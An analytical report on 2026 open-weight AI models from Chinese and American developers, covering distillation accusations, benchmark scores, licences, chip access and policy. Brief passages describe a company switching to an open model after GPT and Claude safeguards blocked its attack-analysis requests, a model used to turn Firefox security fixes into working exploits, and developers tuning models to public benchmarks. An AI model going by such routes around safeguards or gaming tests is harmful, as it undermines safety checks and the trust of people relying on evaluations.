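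The accused companies said very little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had replied when TechInformed reported the story, and Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, who called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

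China's foreign ministry responded to the agencies on 9 September by urging the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) points out that the ministry did not address any of the claims about particular companies.

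### How much did distillation help?

Thompson published his article in July 2026, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. He thought distillation gave Chinese labs a big advantage that had grown over the previous year, though he did not think it explained all of China's success. Reinforcement learning needs practice tasks and a way to judge the attempts, and both are expensive to build. Thompson thought Chinese labs could avoid much of that work by using American models as teachers.

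Lambert and Florian Brand thought he had this backwards. In Lambert's *Open models recap* (2026), a podcast recorded within days of the article, they agreed that Chinese labs used Claude and GPT for early fine-tuning, when a model learns from examples. A record of a strong model's reasoning and tool calls is ideal for that stage. But they argued that a model gains its strongest abilities later, in large-scale reinforcement learning, by practising on its own. Lambert recalled that Thinking Machines' final run had involved 20 to 40 million attempts, and thought paying a leading American model to grade so many would be extremely expensive and slow.

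The cost may be less of an obstacle than he suggested. Thompson lists a price of $5 per million input tokens for Sol, one of the leading American models. If an attempt averages 50,000 tokens, reading 30 million attempts would cost $7.5 million (30 million × 50,000 × $5 / 1 million), plus the cost of generating the grades. Alibaba could afford that. Speed is the better objection, because training has to wait for the grades, and a smaller judge running beside the model can return them much sooner.

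Anthropic's September report partly supports Thompson. Alibaba used Claude to help build its practice environments, and Z.ai used it to write tasks and judge answers. These jobs take far fewer requests than grading every attempt in a long training run, so they are also consistent with Lambert and Brand's account of the main run. Alibaba's largest operation collected Claude's reasoning for fine-tuning, the stage where all three men agree distillation helps.

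Lambert and Brand also argued that if distillation were enough, anyone could catch up with Z.ai's GLM or Kimi K3 by training on its answers, and nobody had. This is good evidence that copying answers can't replace the rest of the work, but weaker evidence about how much Claude helped, since a developer that learns from Kimi has a different teacher. Lambert replied that researchers have repeatedly failed to show that the strongest model makes the best teacher. He said one of the best open collections of reasoning examples still came from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model, and attempts to make a better collection with newer models had disappointed.

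In April, Epoch AI estimated that distillation could let a lab reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, so distillation could narrow that gap without closing it. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, far more than the roughly 4 billion needed to copy R1's reasoning into another model.

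All the parties have interests here. Anthropic sells a closed model and campaigns for export controls, and it argues that the accusations support the case for them. Lambert feared that a crackdown would hurt academics and small companies that distil models legally. In May, before Anthropic reported 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, he told Shao that the company's evidence was too small in scale to show mass theft. The later figures make it hard to dismiss the claim that the labs used Claude heavily. But these figures measure what the labs collected, not how much their models improved, so the agencies' word "core" goes beyond the published evidence.

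### The count after merging

The next table applies different rules to the Chinese developers in Brand and Lambert's December 2025 tiers.

| Rule | Top three tiers | Top two tiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count every developer separately | 9 | 5 |
| Merge Ant Group with Alibaba | 8 | 5 |
| Merge Moonshot AI with Alibaba too | 7 | 4 |
| Merge all developers linked by any investment | 2 | 2 |
| Remove developers whose main model reuses another's weights | 9 | 5 |
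| Remove developers that Anthropic or the US agencies accused of distillation | 3 | 0 |

Counting Ant and Alibaba as one developer is reasonable, and a strict reader might add Moonshot because Alibaba's stake in it is so large. Merging every company with a shared investor would leave only DeepSeek and one huge group that includes direct competitors such as Z.ai and MiniMax. Borrowed weights affect the count only among lower-ranked developers. Removing the Shanghai AI Laboratory because its InternVL models use borrowed weights would reduce the 18 Chinese developers to 17. Skywork is not among the 18, since Lambert and Brand class it as Singaporean, and the evidence that Huawei borrowed weights is too uncertain to justify removing that company.

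Distillation is a poor reason to count Chinese developers as one competitor, since the teacher models were mostly American. It matters more to whether they could stay near the frontier if American companies managed to cut off access. Among the developers in the top three tiers, only Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent were named by neither Anthropic nor the agencies. All three were in the third tier, although Meituan's LongCat-Flash had outscored the best American open model on Arena.

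## January to June 2026: which developers kept up

By the end of April 2026, five Chinese developers had open-weight models within four points of one another at the top of Artificial Analysis's index: Moonshot AI, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax. Brand and Lambert had also placed five Chinese developers in their top two tiers in December. By April, Xiaomi had replaced Alibaba, which kept its strongest models closed. The best American open model scored 11 points below the lowest of the five.

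### The leading group in spring 2026

Artificial Analysis used version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index from February or earlier until early June, so scores from those months are comparable. The top three scores in the table come from its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the M2.7 score from its *MiniMax-M3* (2026), and the last two from its *Gemma 4* (2026). The GLM-5.1 score comes from *Chinese Frontier Model Benchmarks* (2026), a site that compiles independent results.

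| Developer | Model | Total / active parameters (billions) | Licence | Index, version 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | about 1,000 / 32 | Modified MIT | 54 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | about 1,000 / 42 | MIT | 54 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro (preview) | 1,600 / 49 | MIT | 52 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 744 / 40 | MIT | 51 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 | about 230 / 10 | MiniMax's own | 50 |
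| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 27B | 27 / 27 | Apache 2.0 | 42 |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B | 31 / 31 | Apache 2.0 | 39 |

An index score of 50 is a reasonable cut-off, since no open model had reached it before Z.ai's GLM-5 in February, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026). Alibaba's larger open models may have beaten its 27-billion-parameter one, but none made the top three. Lambert said in July that Alibaba's biggest models had never ranked as high as its small ones. A looser test is whether a developer's open model outscores the best American one. This adds Alibaba and brings the count to at least six, compared with two or three on the same test in December.

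The order within the group depends on the test. On GDPval-AA, which tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 1554, GLM-5.1 1535, M2.7 1514 and K2.6 1484, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026). In late April, GLM-5.1 led K2.6 by five points in Arena's vote-based web development ranking.

All five were still behind the best closed models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60 on the index, and the gap was much wider on the hardest tests. The top three open models solved 4 to 12 per cent of the research-level physics problems in the CritPt test, while GPT-5.5 solved 27 per cent. On difficult command-line tasks, the same three models scored 43 to 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 61 per cent.

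In June Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.1, which cut K2.6's score from 54 to 43. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gives Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on the new version, 11 points more than GLM-5.1, which is the same size. GLM-5.2 was seven points ahead of V4 Pro and MiniMax's new M3. Z.ai therefore had a clear lead by mid-June, after two months in which the five had been nearly level.

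### How the five improved

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January and K2.6 on 20 April. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) notes that both are the same size as K2 Thinking. The gains therefore came from training, about which Moonshot disclosed little. K2.6 can split a task among up to 300 copies of itself working in parallel, compared with 100 for K2.5. A coordinating agent hands out the pieces and reassigns them when a copy fails or stalls.

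Moonshot also tested how long K2.6 could work alone by asking it to take the software that runs a small Qwen model, rewrite it in another programming language and make it fast on a Mac. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs* reports that K2.6 worked for more than 12 hours, made over 4,000 tool calls and raised the speed from about 15 to 193 tokens per second, about 20 per cent faster than LM Studio on the same machine. Moonshot chose this single demonstration, so it is weak evidence of how often such long tasks succeed.

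Z.ai and DeepSeek built larger models. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, more than twice as many as GLM-4.5, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. It also uses the sparse attention that DeepSeek introduced with V3.2. Z.ai released the weights at 16 bits each, so they take up 1,490 gigabytes and would need 19 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. K2 Thinking has more parameters but needs only eight of these processors because its experts are stored at 4 bits per weight.

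DeepSeek announced V4 as a preview on 24 April, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. It was DeepSeek's first new architecture since V3, and V4 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, about eight times as many as V3.2. V4 Pro scored ten points more than V3.2 on the index, but running the index on it cost $1,071, compared with $71 for V3.2 and $4,811 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. When V4 Pro lacked the answer to a factual question, it answered anyway 94 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for K2.6.

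Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, thought V4 Pro seemed weak for its size and that the smaller V4 Flash was the better release. Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. It scored 47 on the index, and the run cost $113.

Xiaomi had made the most progress. Its first open language model, released in April 2025, had 7 billion parameters. Stanford's brief did not mention the company. A year after that first model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro tied for first among open models. Brand and Lambert found that it matched K2.6 and GLM-5.1 both in actual use and on benchmarks. They list its licence as Apache 2.0, but Xiaomi says it is MIT.

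MiniMax's M3 scored 55 on version 4.0 in early June, higher than any model in the table. MiniMax had not yet published the weights but promised them within about ten days. GLM-5.2 came out eight days later, so M3 had little or no time as the leading open model. M3 has about 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*. Unlike V4 Pro, it left most questions in the same factual test unanswered, attempting only 31 per cent and getting 15 per cent of the total right.

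### Alibaba's closed flagships

Alibaba released open Qwen3.5 models in February and an open 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model in the spring, but it sold its strongest models only through an API. BestHub noted that Qwen3.6-Plus was closed, and Qwen3.7-Plus was too. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs* counts Qwen3.6 Max Preview, which scored 52, as an open model. Artificial Analysis ranked V4 Pro, which had the same score, alone in second place among open models, so it did not count Qwen3.6 Max Preview as open.

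By mid-June Qwen3.7-Max had reached 57 on version 4.0, matching the April scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis expected M3 to lead the open models with 55, so it can't have considered Qwen3.7-Max open either. Nobody outside Alibaba could therefore download the highest-scoring Chinese model of the half-year. A count of Chinese developers near the frontier that ignores openness would include Alibaba.

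Closing its flagship models did not obviously hurt Alibaba's standing with people who run small models. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million Hugging Face downloads of Qwen models in February, the month Qwen3.5 came out, compared with 71.2 million for the next eight large developers combined. In July, Alibaba announced that its next big model would be open.

### MiniMax tightens its licences

MiniMax released M2 under the MIT licence in October 2025. For M2.7, it allowed free non-commercial use but required written permission for commercial use. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *license*, a user asked whether writing a commercial application with the model's help would need permission. A company unsure of the answer may prefer a slightly weaker model under an MIT licence.

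M3's licence is less strict for small businesses. The terms MiniMax published with the weights require commercial users to display "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify the company. Only those whose products earn more than $20 million a year need written permission. Moonshot's clause starts at $20 million a month, 12 times MiniMax's threshold, and requires only attribution. MiniMax also prohibits military use.

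In July Brand described MiniMax's licences as increasingly restrictive. They have become more restrictive since M2, though M3's terms are looser than M2.7's. If standard permissive licences are required, the leading group shrinks to Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Z.ai, with Moonshot a close fourth.

### Tencent starts again

Tencent spent the first half of 2026 rebuilding its language models under Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher. Longport's *Tencent Hy3 Preview Launches, Report Card Released After Yao Shunyu's Join* describes him as chief AI scientist and head of the infrastructure and language-model departments. Tencent began training the first model under his leadership at the end of January and released it on 23 April. Tencent's *Hy3 preview* gives its size as 295 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active.

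Tencent reported that Hy3 scored 74.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, slightly above the 73.1 per cent DeepSeek had reported for V3.2 in December. In Tencent's comparison of base models, Hy3 did better than Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3 and GLM-4.5 on mathematics but worse than K2 on factual recall. Those three models were nine to 16 months old by April 2026, so the comparison does not show that Tencent was among the leaders at that time.

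Tencent released the preview under its own licence, which still had geographical restrictions. On 6 July, just after the half-year ended, Tencent (2026) released the full Hy3 under Apache 2.0. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reported that the change removed those restrictions and that open-model developers welcomed it. Europeans, whom Tencent's 2025 licence had excluded, could now use its main model legally. Tencent said that daily token use of Hy3 had grown 20-fold since the preview, but much of that came from its own products.

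### The rest of the dozen

StepFun released Step 3.5 Flash on 1 February, and by June Step 3.7 Flash was available under Apache 2.0. *Chinese Frontier Model Benchmarks* has no index score for the newer model, so its place relative to the leading five is uncertain. Ant Group updated its trillion-parameter models in February with Ling 2.5 and Ring 2.5. Lambert said in July that Ant and Meituan had very strong models that had not gained wide use among outside developers.

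The Decoder's January article named Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei, Baichuan and 01.AI, among others. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reviews the ten main open releases of January and February, and none came from these five developers. Lambert did not mention any of them either when he went through the Chinese developers in July, although he said he might have forgotten some. They could easily have released small or specialised models that neither list covers, but a large general-purpose model from ByteDance or Baidu would have been much harder to overlook.

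Baidu had still not released the weights of ERNIE 5.0 in February, and there is little sign that Baichuan has moved back from medical models or 01.AI from business software. Huawei may now matter more as a chip supplier than as a model developer. Brand mentioned speculation that Meituan had used Huawei processors to train a LongCat model released in July.

### Chips, revenue and two stock listings

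Some leaders of these labs were less confident than their benchmark scores might suggest. At a meeting in Beijing in January, Justin Lin, then Qwen's technical lead, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at "below 20 percent". Liu reports in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* that Lin thought even 20 per cent was very optimistic. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, told the same meeting that the gap might be widening.

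Lin's explanation was that American companies could put huge amounts of computing power into research on the next generation of models, while Chinese labs had little to spare. His estimate was about whether Chinese labs would overtake American ones, so it could still hold if Chinese labs stayed only a few points behind for years.

Export controls kept the newest Nvidia chips out of China, and Chinese chip-makers could not produce enough of their own. The US government had approved sales of the older H200, and Reuters reported that Beijing had conditionally allowed DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to buy some. Moonshot, Xiaomi, Z.ai and MiniMax were not on that list. If the list was complete, four of the five leading open developers lacked a source of chips that weaker ones had.

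They kept up anyway, and in July Lambert and Brand offered some reasons, though neither had figures to support them. Lambert believed that the labs had far more computing power than a generation earlier, partly because they were using restricted chips outside China or smuggling them in. Brand said the labs had few customers to serve, which left more of their chips for training.

Having few customers is also a financial problem. Jenny Xiao of the investment firm Leonis Capital told Liu that Chinese consumers and businesses don't pay for software, and that the start-ups were rushing to go public because they were spending their cash quickly. Z.ai raised $560 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January and MiniMax raised $620 million. Their combined $1.18 billion is well below the roughly $2 billion that Reflection, an American start-up, had raised before it released any models.

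Z.ai's shares rose 34 per cent on the day it released its next model, GLM-5, and it raised the price of its coding subscription by 30 per cent that week, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. Brand thought being a public company also created a tension for MiniMax, whose licences had become stricter. Shareholders who want revenue may dislike letting other hosts sell access to a model without paying the developer.

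### Gemma 4, Nemotron 3 Super and Trinity Large

The ten highest-scoring open models at the end of April were all Chinese. The two best from other countries were Google's Gemma 4 31B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, both American.

Google released Gemma 4 in four sizes, and the largest scored 29 points higher than Gemma 3 27B. Unlike Gemma 3, the new models can reason at length before answering. Google also replaced its own licence with Apache 2.0, which Brand and Lambert considered even more important than the new sizes, because custom terms had left companies unsure what they were allowed to do.

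| Gemma 4 model | Total / active parameters (billions) | Index, version 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31B | 31 / 31 | 39 |
| 26B A4B | 27 / 4 | 31 |
| E4B | 8 / not stated | 19 |
| E2B | 5.1 / 2.3 | 15 |

The 31-billion-parameter Gemma model scored only three points below DeepSeek V3.2, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Gemma fits on one 80-gigabyte processor. But it is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, so each token takes about as much computation as in Kimi K2.6, which activates 32 billion parameters. Gemma saves computation mainly by generating fewer tokens. It used 39 million output tokens on the index, while K2.6 used about 160 million for reasoning alone.

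Google was still behind Alibaba at this size. Qwen3.5 27B scored three points higher than Gemma, mostly because it was better at agent tasks, though it used two and a half times as many tokens. In the class with 3 to 4 billion active parameters, Alibaba led 37 to 31.

Other American developers also concentrated on small models. Liquid AI trained a 350-million-parameter model on 28 trillion tokens, almost as many as Z.ai used for GLM-5, which is more than 2,000 times larger. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has between 100 and 250 billion parameters, improved on the company's December model and quickly gained users.

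Arcee moved further beyond its earlier work, releasing Trinity Large on 27 January, eight weeks after the 26-billion-parameter Trinity Mini. It later added a reasoning version, which Brand and Lambert called one of the best Western open models and which led OpenRouter's charts for a while. Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3 Super remained the best two models from outside China on the index. Arcee had shown that an American start-up could train a large open model, but the United States still had no developer in the leading group on independent scores.

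## July to December 2026: larger Chinese models and new American entrants

In June 2026 the best American open-weight models were well behind those of five Chinese developers. Over the next six months Moonshot AI pulled ahead of its Chinese rivals with models of about 3 trillion parameters, while Meta, Thinking Machines and Amazon released large American ones. By December the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

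### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the model came third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights, which Moonshot had promised to do by 27 July, let other companies serve the customers it couldn't.

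Each layer of K3 has 896 experts, and a token uses 16 of them, or 1.8 per cent. K2 used eight of 384, or 2.1 per cent. K3 also uses a form of linear attention that Moonshot calls Kimi Delta Attention. The simplest versions of linear attention add each new token to a running summary of the text, so older information gradually blurs. With a delta rule, the layer retrieves what the summary already holds for the new token before storing only the difference. Another change, Attention Residuals, improves the flow of information between layers.

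Moonshot estimated that these changes, together with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computation into ability. Alibaba's latest Qwen models and Nvidia's Nemotron models also used related designs, although MiniMax had gone back to standard attention in October 2025.

K3 came closest to the best closed models in programming. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists scores of 88.3 for K3 and 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. On FrontierSWE, a set of real software-engineering jobs, K3 scored 81.2 and Claude Fable 5 86.6. Fable 5 also led K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work, which means it would win about 63 per cent of comparisons. The companies selling the models ran most of these tests themselves. Lambert and Brand, discussing K3 on 22 July, thought it wrote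 simpler, more readable code than OpenAI's programming agent but missed unusual cases.

K3's size probably slowed its spread. The model would take up about 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, the format Moonshot had used for K2 Thinking's experts. That is more than twice as much as K2 Thinking. Lambert and Brand said that just loading K3 took a whole server of Nvidia's B300 processors, and that companies might need an extra month before they could fine-tune it at scale.

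Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes the model as K3 with further post-training. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recorded an index score of 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. Moonshot charged half as much for K3.1 Pro as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5.

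Despite the score, users' reactions were mixed. Lambert noted in *Interconnects* that K3.1 Pro scored about 20 points below GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench Science. He and Brand suspected that Moonshot had trained it mainly on tasks with clear goals, which leaves a model less prepared for long projects where it has to explore before it knows what to do.

### Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meituan

Z.ai had led the open-weight field in June with GLM-5.2. It announced GLM-5.3 on 18 August and published the weights on 4 September, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*.

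On the weekend after K3's launch, Alibaba announced that Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, would have open weights. The company had previously kept its largest models closed. If Alibaba did publish the weights, the release drew little attention. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture given on 22 October, includes a timeline of key open-weight models whose only entries after June are K3 and GLM-5.3.

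DeepSeek V4 was still a preview in late July, and the company was updating its API version daily. By mid-October it had moved on to V4.1 Flash, so the full V4 probably came out in between. Lambert thought V4.1 Flash was much faster than K3.1 Pro and not far behind it on the index, which made the larger model hard to justify for routine programming. DeepSeek was also popular enough to charge more. On 3 August it overtook Google as the most requested developer on OpenRouter, and on 16 August it raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Mozilla lists this as the first such increase for an open model.

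Meituan released a LongCat model in early July and said it had trained it entirely on Chinese chips. Meituan didn't name the chips, but Lambert and Brand thought the claim was very likely true. If it is, a developer outside the leading group could train its models without the Nvidia processors that American export controls restrict. The claim doesn't show how much longer the training took or how much more it cost.

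The leading developers also began selling access to models before releasing the weights. GLM-5.3's weights came out 17 days after the announcement and K3.1 Pro's 12 days after. A year earlier, Chinese companies had often published weights within hours or days of finishing training. During the delay, the developer is briefly the only seller of its model.

### New American models

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July. It has about a trillion parameters, and Lambert and Brand considered its scores decent but short of the frontier. The company sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, so it cared more about making a model customers could adapt to their own tasks than about high scores. Inkling 2 Small followed on 5 November. Lambert called it the best Western open model in a while, though still far behind K3.1 Pro.

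Poolside, another American start-up, released three or four open models in the two or three months before late July. Reflection introduced its first model, Beam, on 5 October. It announced Beam's scores but had not published the weights by 17 October.

Nvidia kept releasing Nemotron models, but its commitment looked less certain in mid-November, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Lambert expected much of the company's funding for open models to end. On 1 December, Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super for the first quarter of 2027. By 2 December, Lambert and Brand (2026) were calling the affair a "blip" in *Podcast #21*.

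Meta returned to open weights on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and its context as a million tokens. Meta had adapted it to run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, enough for at most about 10 bits per parameter. At 8 bits, each token would require reading 42 gigabytes of weights, so one machine's memory bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second would limit output to about 29 tokens a second.

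In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) placed Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM-5.3 and K3. He estimated that the American releases had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Without Muse Spark Open and Beam, he wrote, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. The number of companies behind those models was probably much smaller.

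The French developer Mistral announced its trillion-parameter Large 4 in the same month and published the weights in late October. Large 4 scored 38 on the version of the index on which K3.1 Pro scored 55.

On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, an open model with about 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. Few people had expected an open model from Amazon, which had shut its main AI lab in July. Lambert said Amazon's chief executive had told investors that customers wanted a good open model and were worried about long-term dependence on China.

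Amazon's Ergo and Meta's Muse Spark Open both came with restrictive licences. Companies that deploy Meta's model and earn more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement, and products must display "Built with Muse". Meta's terms also cover the model's output, so it is unclear whether other developers can safely train on its answers. Amazon's licence requires some companies to share revenue. Brand doubted that the income would matter to a company of Amazon's size, and thought the requirement would create a lot of legal work for Amazon and its customers.

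Some Chinese developers also tightened their licences. Moonshot requires larger companies that sell access to K3 to sign a separate agreement, and Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2's MIT licence with one that requires a security review of companies with more than $10 billion in revenue. DeepSeek and Xiaomi kept the MIT licence, and Alibaba kept Apache 2.0 for its open Qwen models. A count limited to models with standard permissive licences would now exclude the newest models from Moonshot and Z.ai.

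### The July tier list and its forecast

On 22 July, Lambert and Brand revised the top of their December 2025 ranking of developers. They put Moonshot and Z.ai at the frontier, with DeepSeek and Alibaba as close competitors. They expected MiniMax to release a much larger model and still be a close competitor at the end of the year. These were the same five companies as in December, in a different order. None was American, but Lambert and Brand forecast that an American developer would join the top group by late November, most likely Nvidia, Thinking Machines or Reflection.

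They returned to the American gap in their 2 December podcast, though its list of topics doesn't include a new ranking. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index, released in late October, still allows a rough check of the forecast. Apart from Mistral's, the scores in the table are approximate, as Lambert gave them from memory.

| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | Index, version 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
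| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 4 November | low 40s |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 1 December | 38 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines (US) | 5 November | close to GLM-5.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 4 September | low 30s |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | late October | 26 |

On scores alone, the forecast was about right. Inkling 2 Small was roughly level with the best model from Z.ai, which Lambert and Brand had placed at the frontier in July. But Z.ai had announced that model 11 weeks earlier and was expected to replace it soon. Ergo has a stronger claim to be in the top group, but it came a day after the deadline and from a company Lambert and Brand hadn't named.

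Ergo also changed how many Chinese developers had an open model that outscored the best American one. In April at least six did. In early December Moonshot clearly did, while Z.ai no longer did. DeepSeek and Xiaomi had newer models that may have outscored Ergo, but the evidence is weaker.

The American companies had taken a long time to get this close, even though several had more money than Moonshot. Lambert quoted a podcast in which Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, argued that they mainly lacked talent. Patel said most of the best American researchers worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the rest were spread over a hundred start-ups. He thought Moonshot's staff were probably as skilled as those at the leading American labs. Ergo is some evidence against Patel's explanation, since Amazon was not on his list and had just made deep cuts to its AI research.

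### How many months behind the closed models?

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models ranged from about two to ten months. Reasonably good evidence supports an estimate of three to five months for programming and general ability. The gap was wider in cybersecurity, visual reasoning and tests with secret questions.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it measured | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
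| Epoch AI | 29 May | Capabilities Index, average since January | 4 months |
| Interconnects | July | Overall judgement after K3 | 3 to 5 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of the tasks a model can finish | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | 23 September | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | 16 October | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December | Progress Index, K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
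| Raschka | 3 December | Progress Index, Ergo | 177 days |

The last two figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and show how much the measured gap depends on the date chosen. The Progress Index, also from Artificial Analysis, puts models from different periods on one scale. For each open model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. That gives a gap of 52 days when Moonshot put the model on its API, 64 days when it published the weights and 93 days on 3 December. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

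Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out. By the same method, K3 had been 95 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 130 and Llama 3.1 405B 71. These figures compare publicly available models. Closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the real gap was longer.

Mozilla used data from METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task a model can complete. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person takes to do it, and records the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If open models are 4.4 months behind, the best closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74 times as long as the best open models can. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Mozilla's calculation is simplified, and a small change in either rate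 would move that date a lot.

Open models lag further behind closed ones in some skills than in others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists GLM-5.3 as the best open model in cybersecurity in October, six to seven months behind closed models. That lag is two or three months longer than Epoch AI's figure for general ability. Lambert says this is because open developers concentrate on a narrower range of skills, mostly programming, where they have the most users.

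The gap is wider still on benchmarks with secret questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Developers can more easily make training data for a test when they know what its questions look like. Lambert thought the best open developers did this a little and the worst did it a lot. But he also complained that outsiders can't find the mistakes in private tests.

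The new version of the Intelligence Index had a similar effect. K3.1 Pro had come within three points of the top score on the old version, but a week later it trailed eight closed models on the new one. Difficult science tests, on which open models are particularly weak, make up a quarter of the new index. Lambert thought the old version had made open models look better than they were, but worried that the new one could give too little weight to the ordinary programming work that companies use them for.

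SemiAnalysis found a similar problem over a longer period. It scaled scores so that the best result in each period was 100. On the earliest tests, Llama 2 scored 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. No open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-4o. Open models eventually do well on any fixed set of tests, so the gap can close on an old set even while closed models move ahead on harder work.

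### Policies that could narrow the field

In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai within days of K3's launch, Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI and to spreading it worldwide, but gave few details. Interconnects knew of no senior Chinese leader who had publicly addressed open-source AI before. It took the speech's timing as a sign that the government didn't consider current open models very dangerous, and expected the government to step in if that changed. Chinese developers therefore had political support for staying open, but no guarantee that this support would extend to much stronger models.

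American officials had considered several ways to restrict Chinese models. Axios, quoted by Interconnects in July, reported four proposals from the previous year:

- The Commerce Department would add several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would cut off American access to them without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office would advise American companies against using Chinese models.
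- An executive order would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department would use its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. Lambert still thought a single serious cyberattack using a Chinese open model could lead to one.

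The concern has some basis. When developers of the Firefox browser publish a security fix, users remain exposed until they receive the update. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

The main argument against a ban is that it would restrict defenders more than attackers. Lambert and Brand described how Hugging Face tried to analyse an attack on its own systems in July. The safeguards on GPT and Claude blocked the requests, so the company used a GLM model instead. Under a ban, American companies would lose that option, while attackers abroad could keep using the same weights. This argument is convincing as long as American companies can't get an equally capable model elsewhere, but Muse Spark Open and Ergo have already weakened it.

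Chinese developers would lose American users under a ban, but they could still train new models. Limits on their access to chips might stop them, especially if those limits covered the restricted processors that Lambert believed the labs were using in countries such as Malaysia. In November the newsletter ChinaTalk published two articles about American efforts to close this "remote access loophole", one of which predicted that the new rule would slow China's AI. The effect would depend on how many developers could train on Chinese chips, as Meituan says it did.
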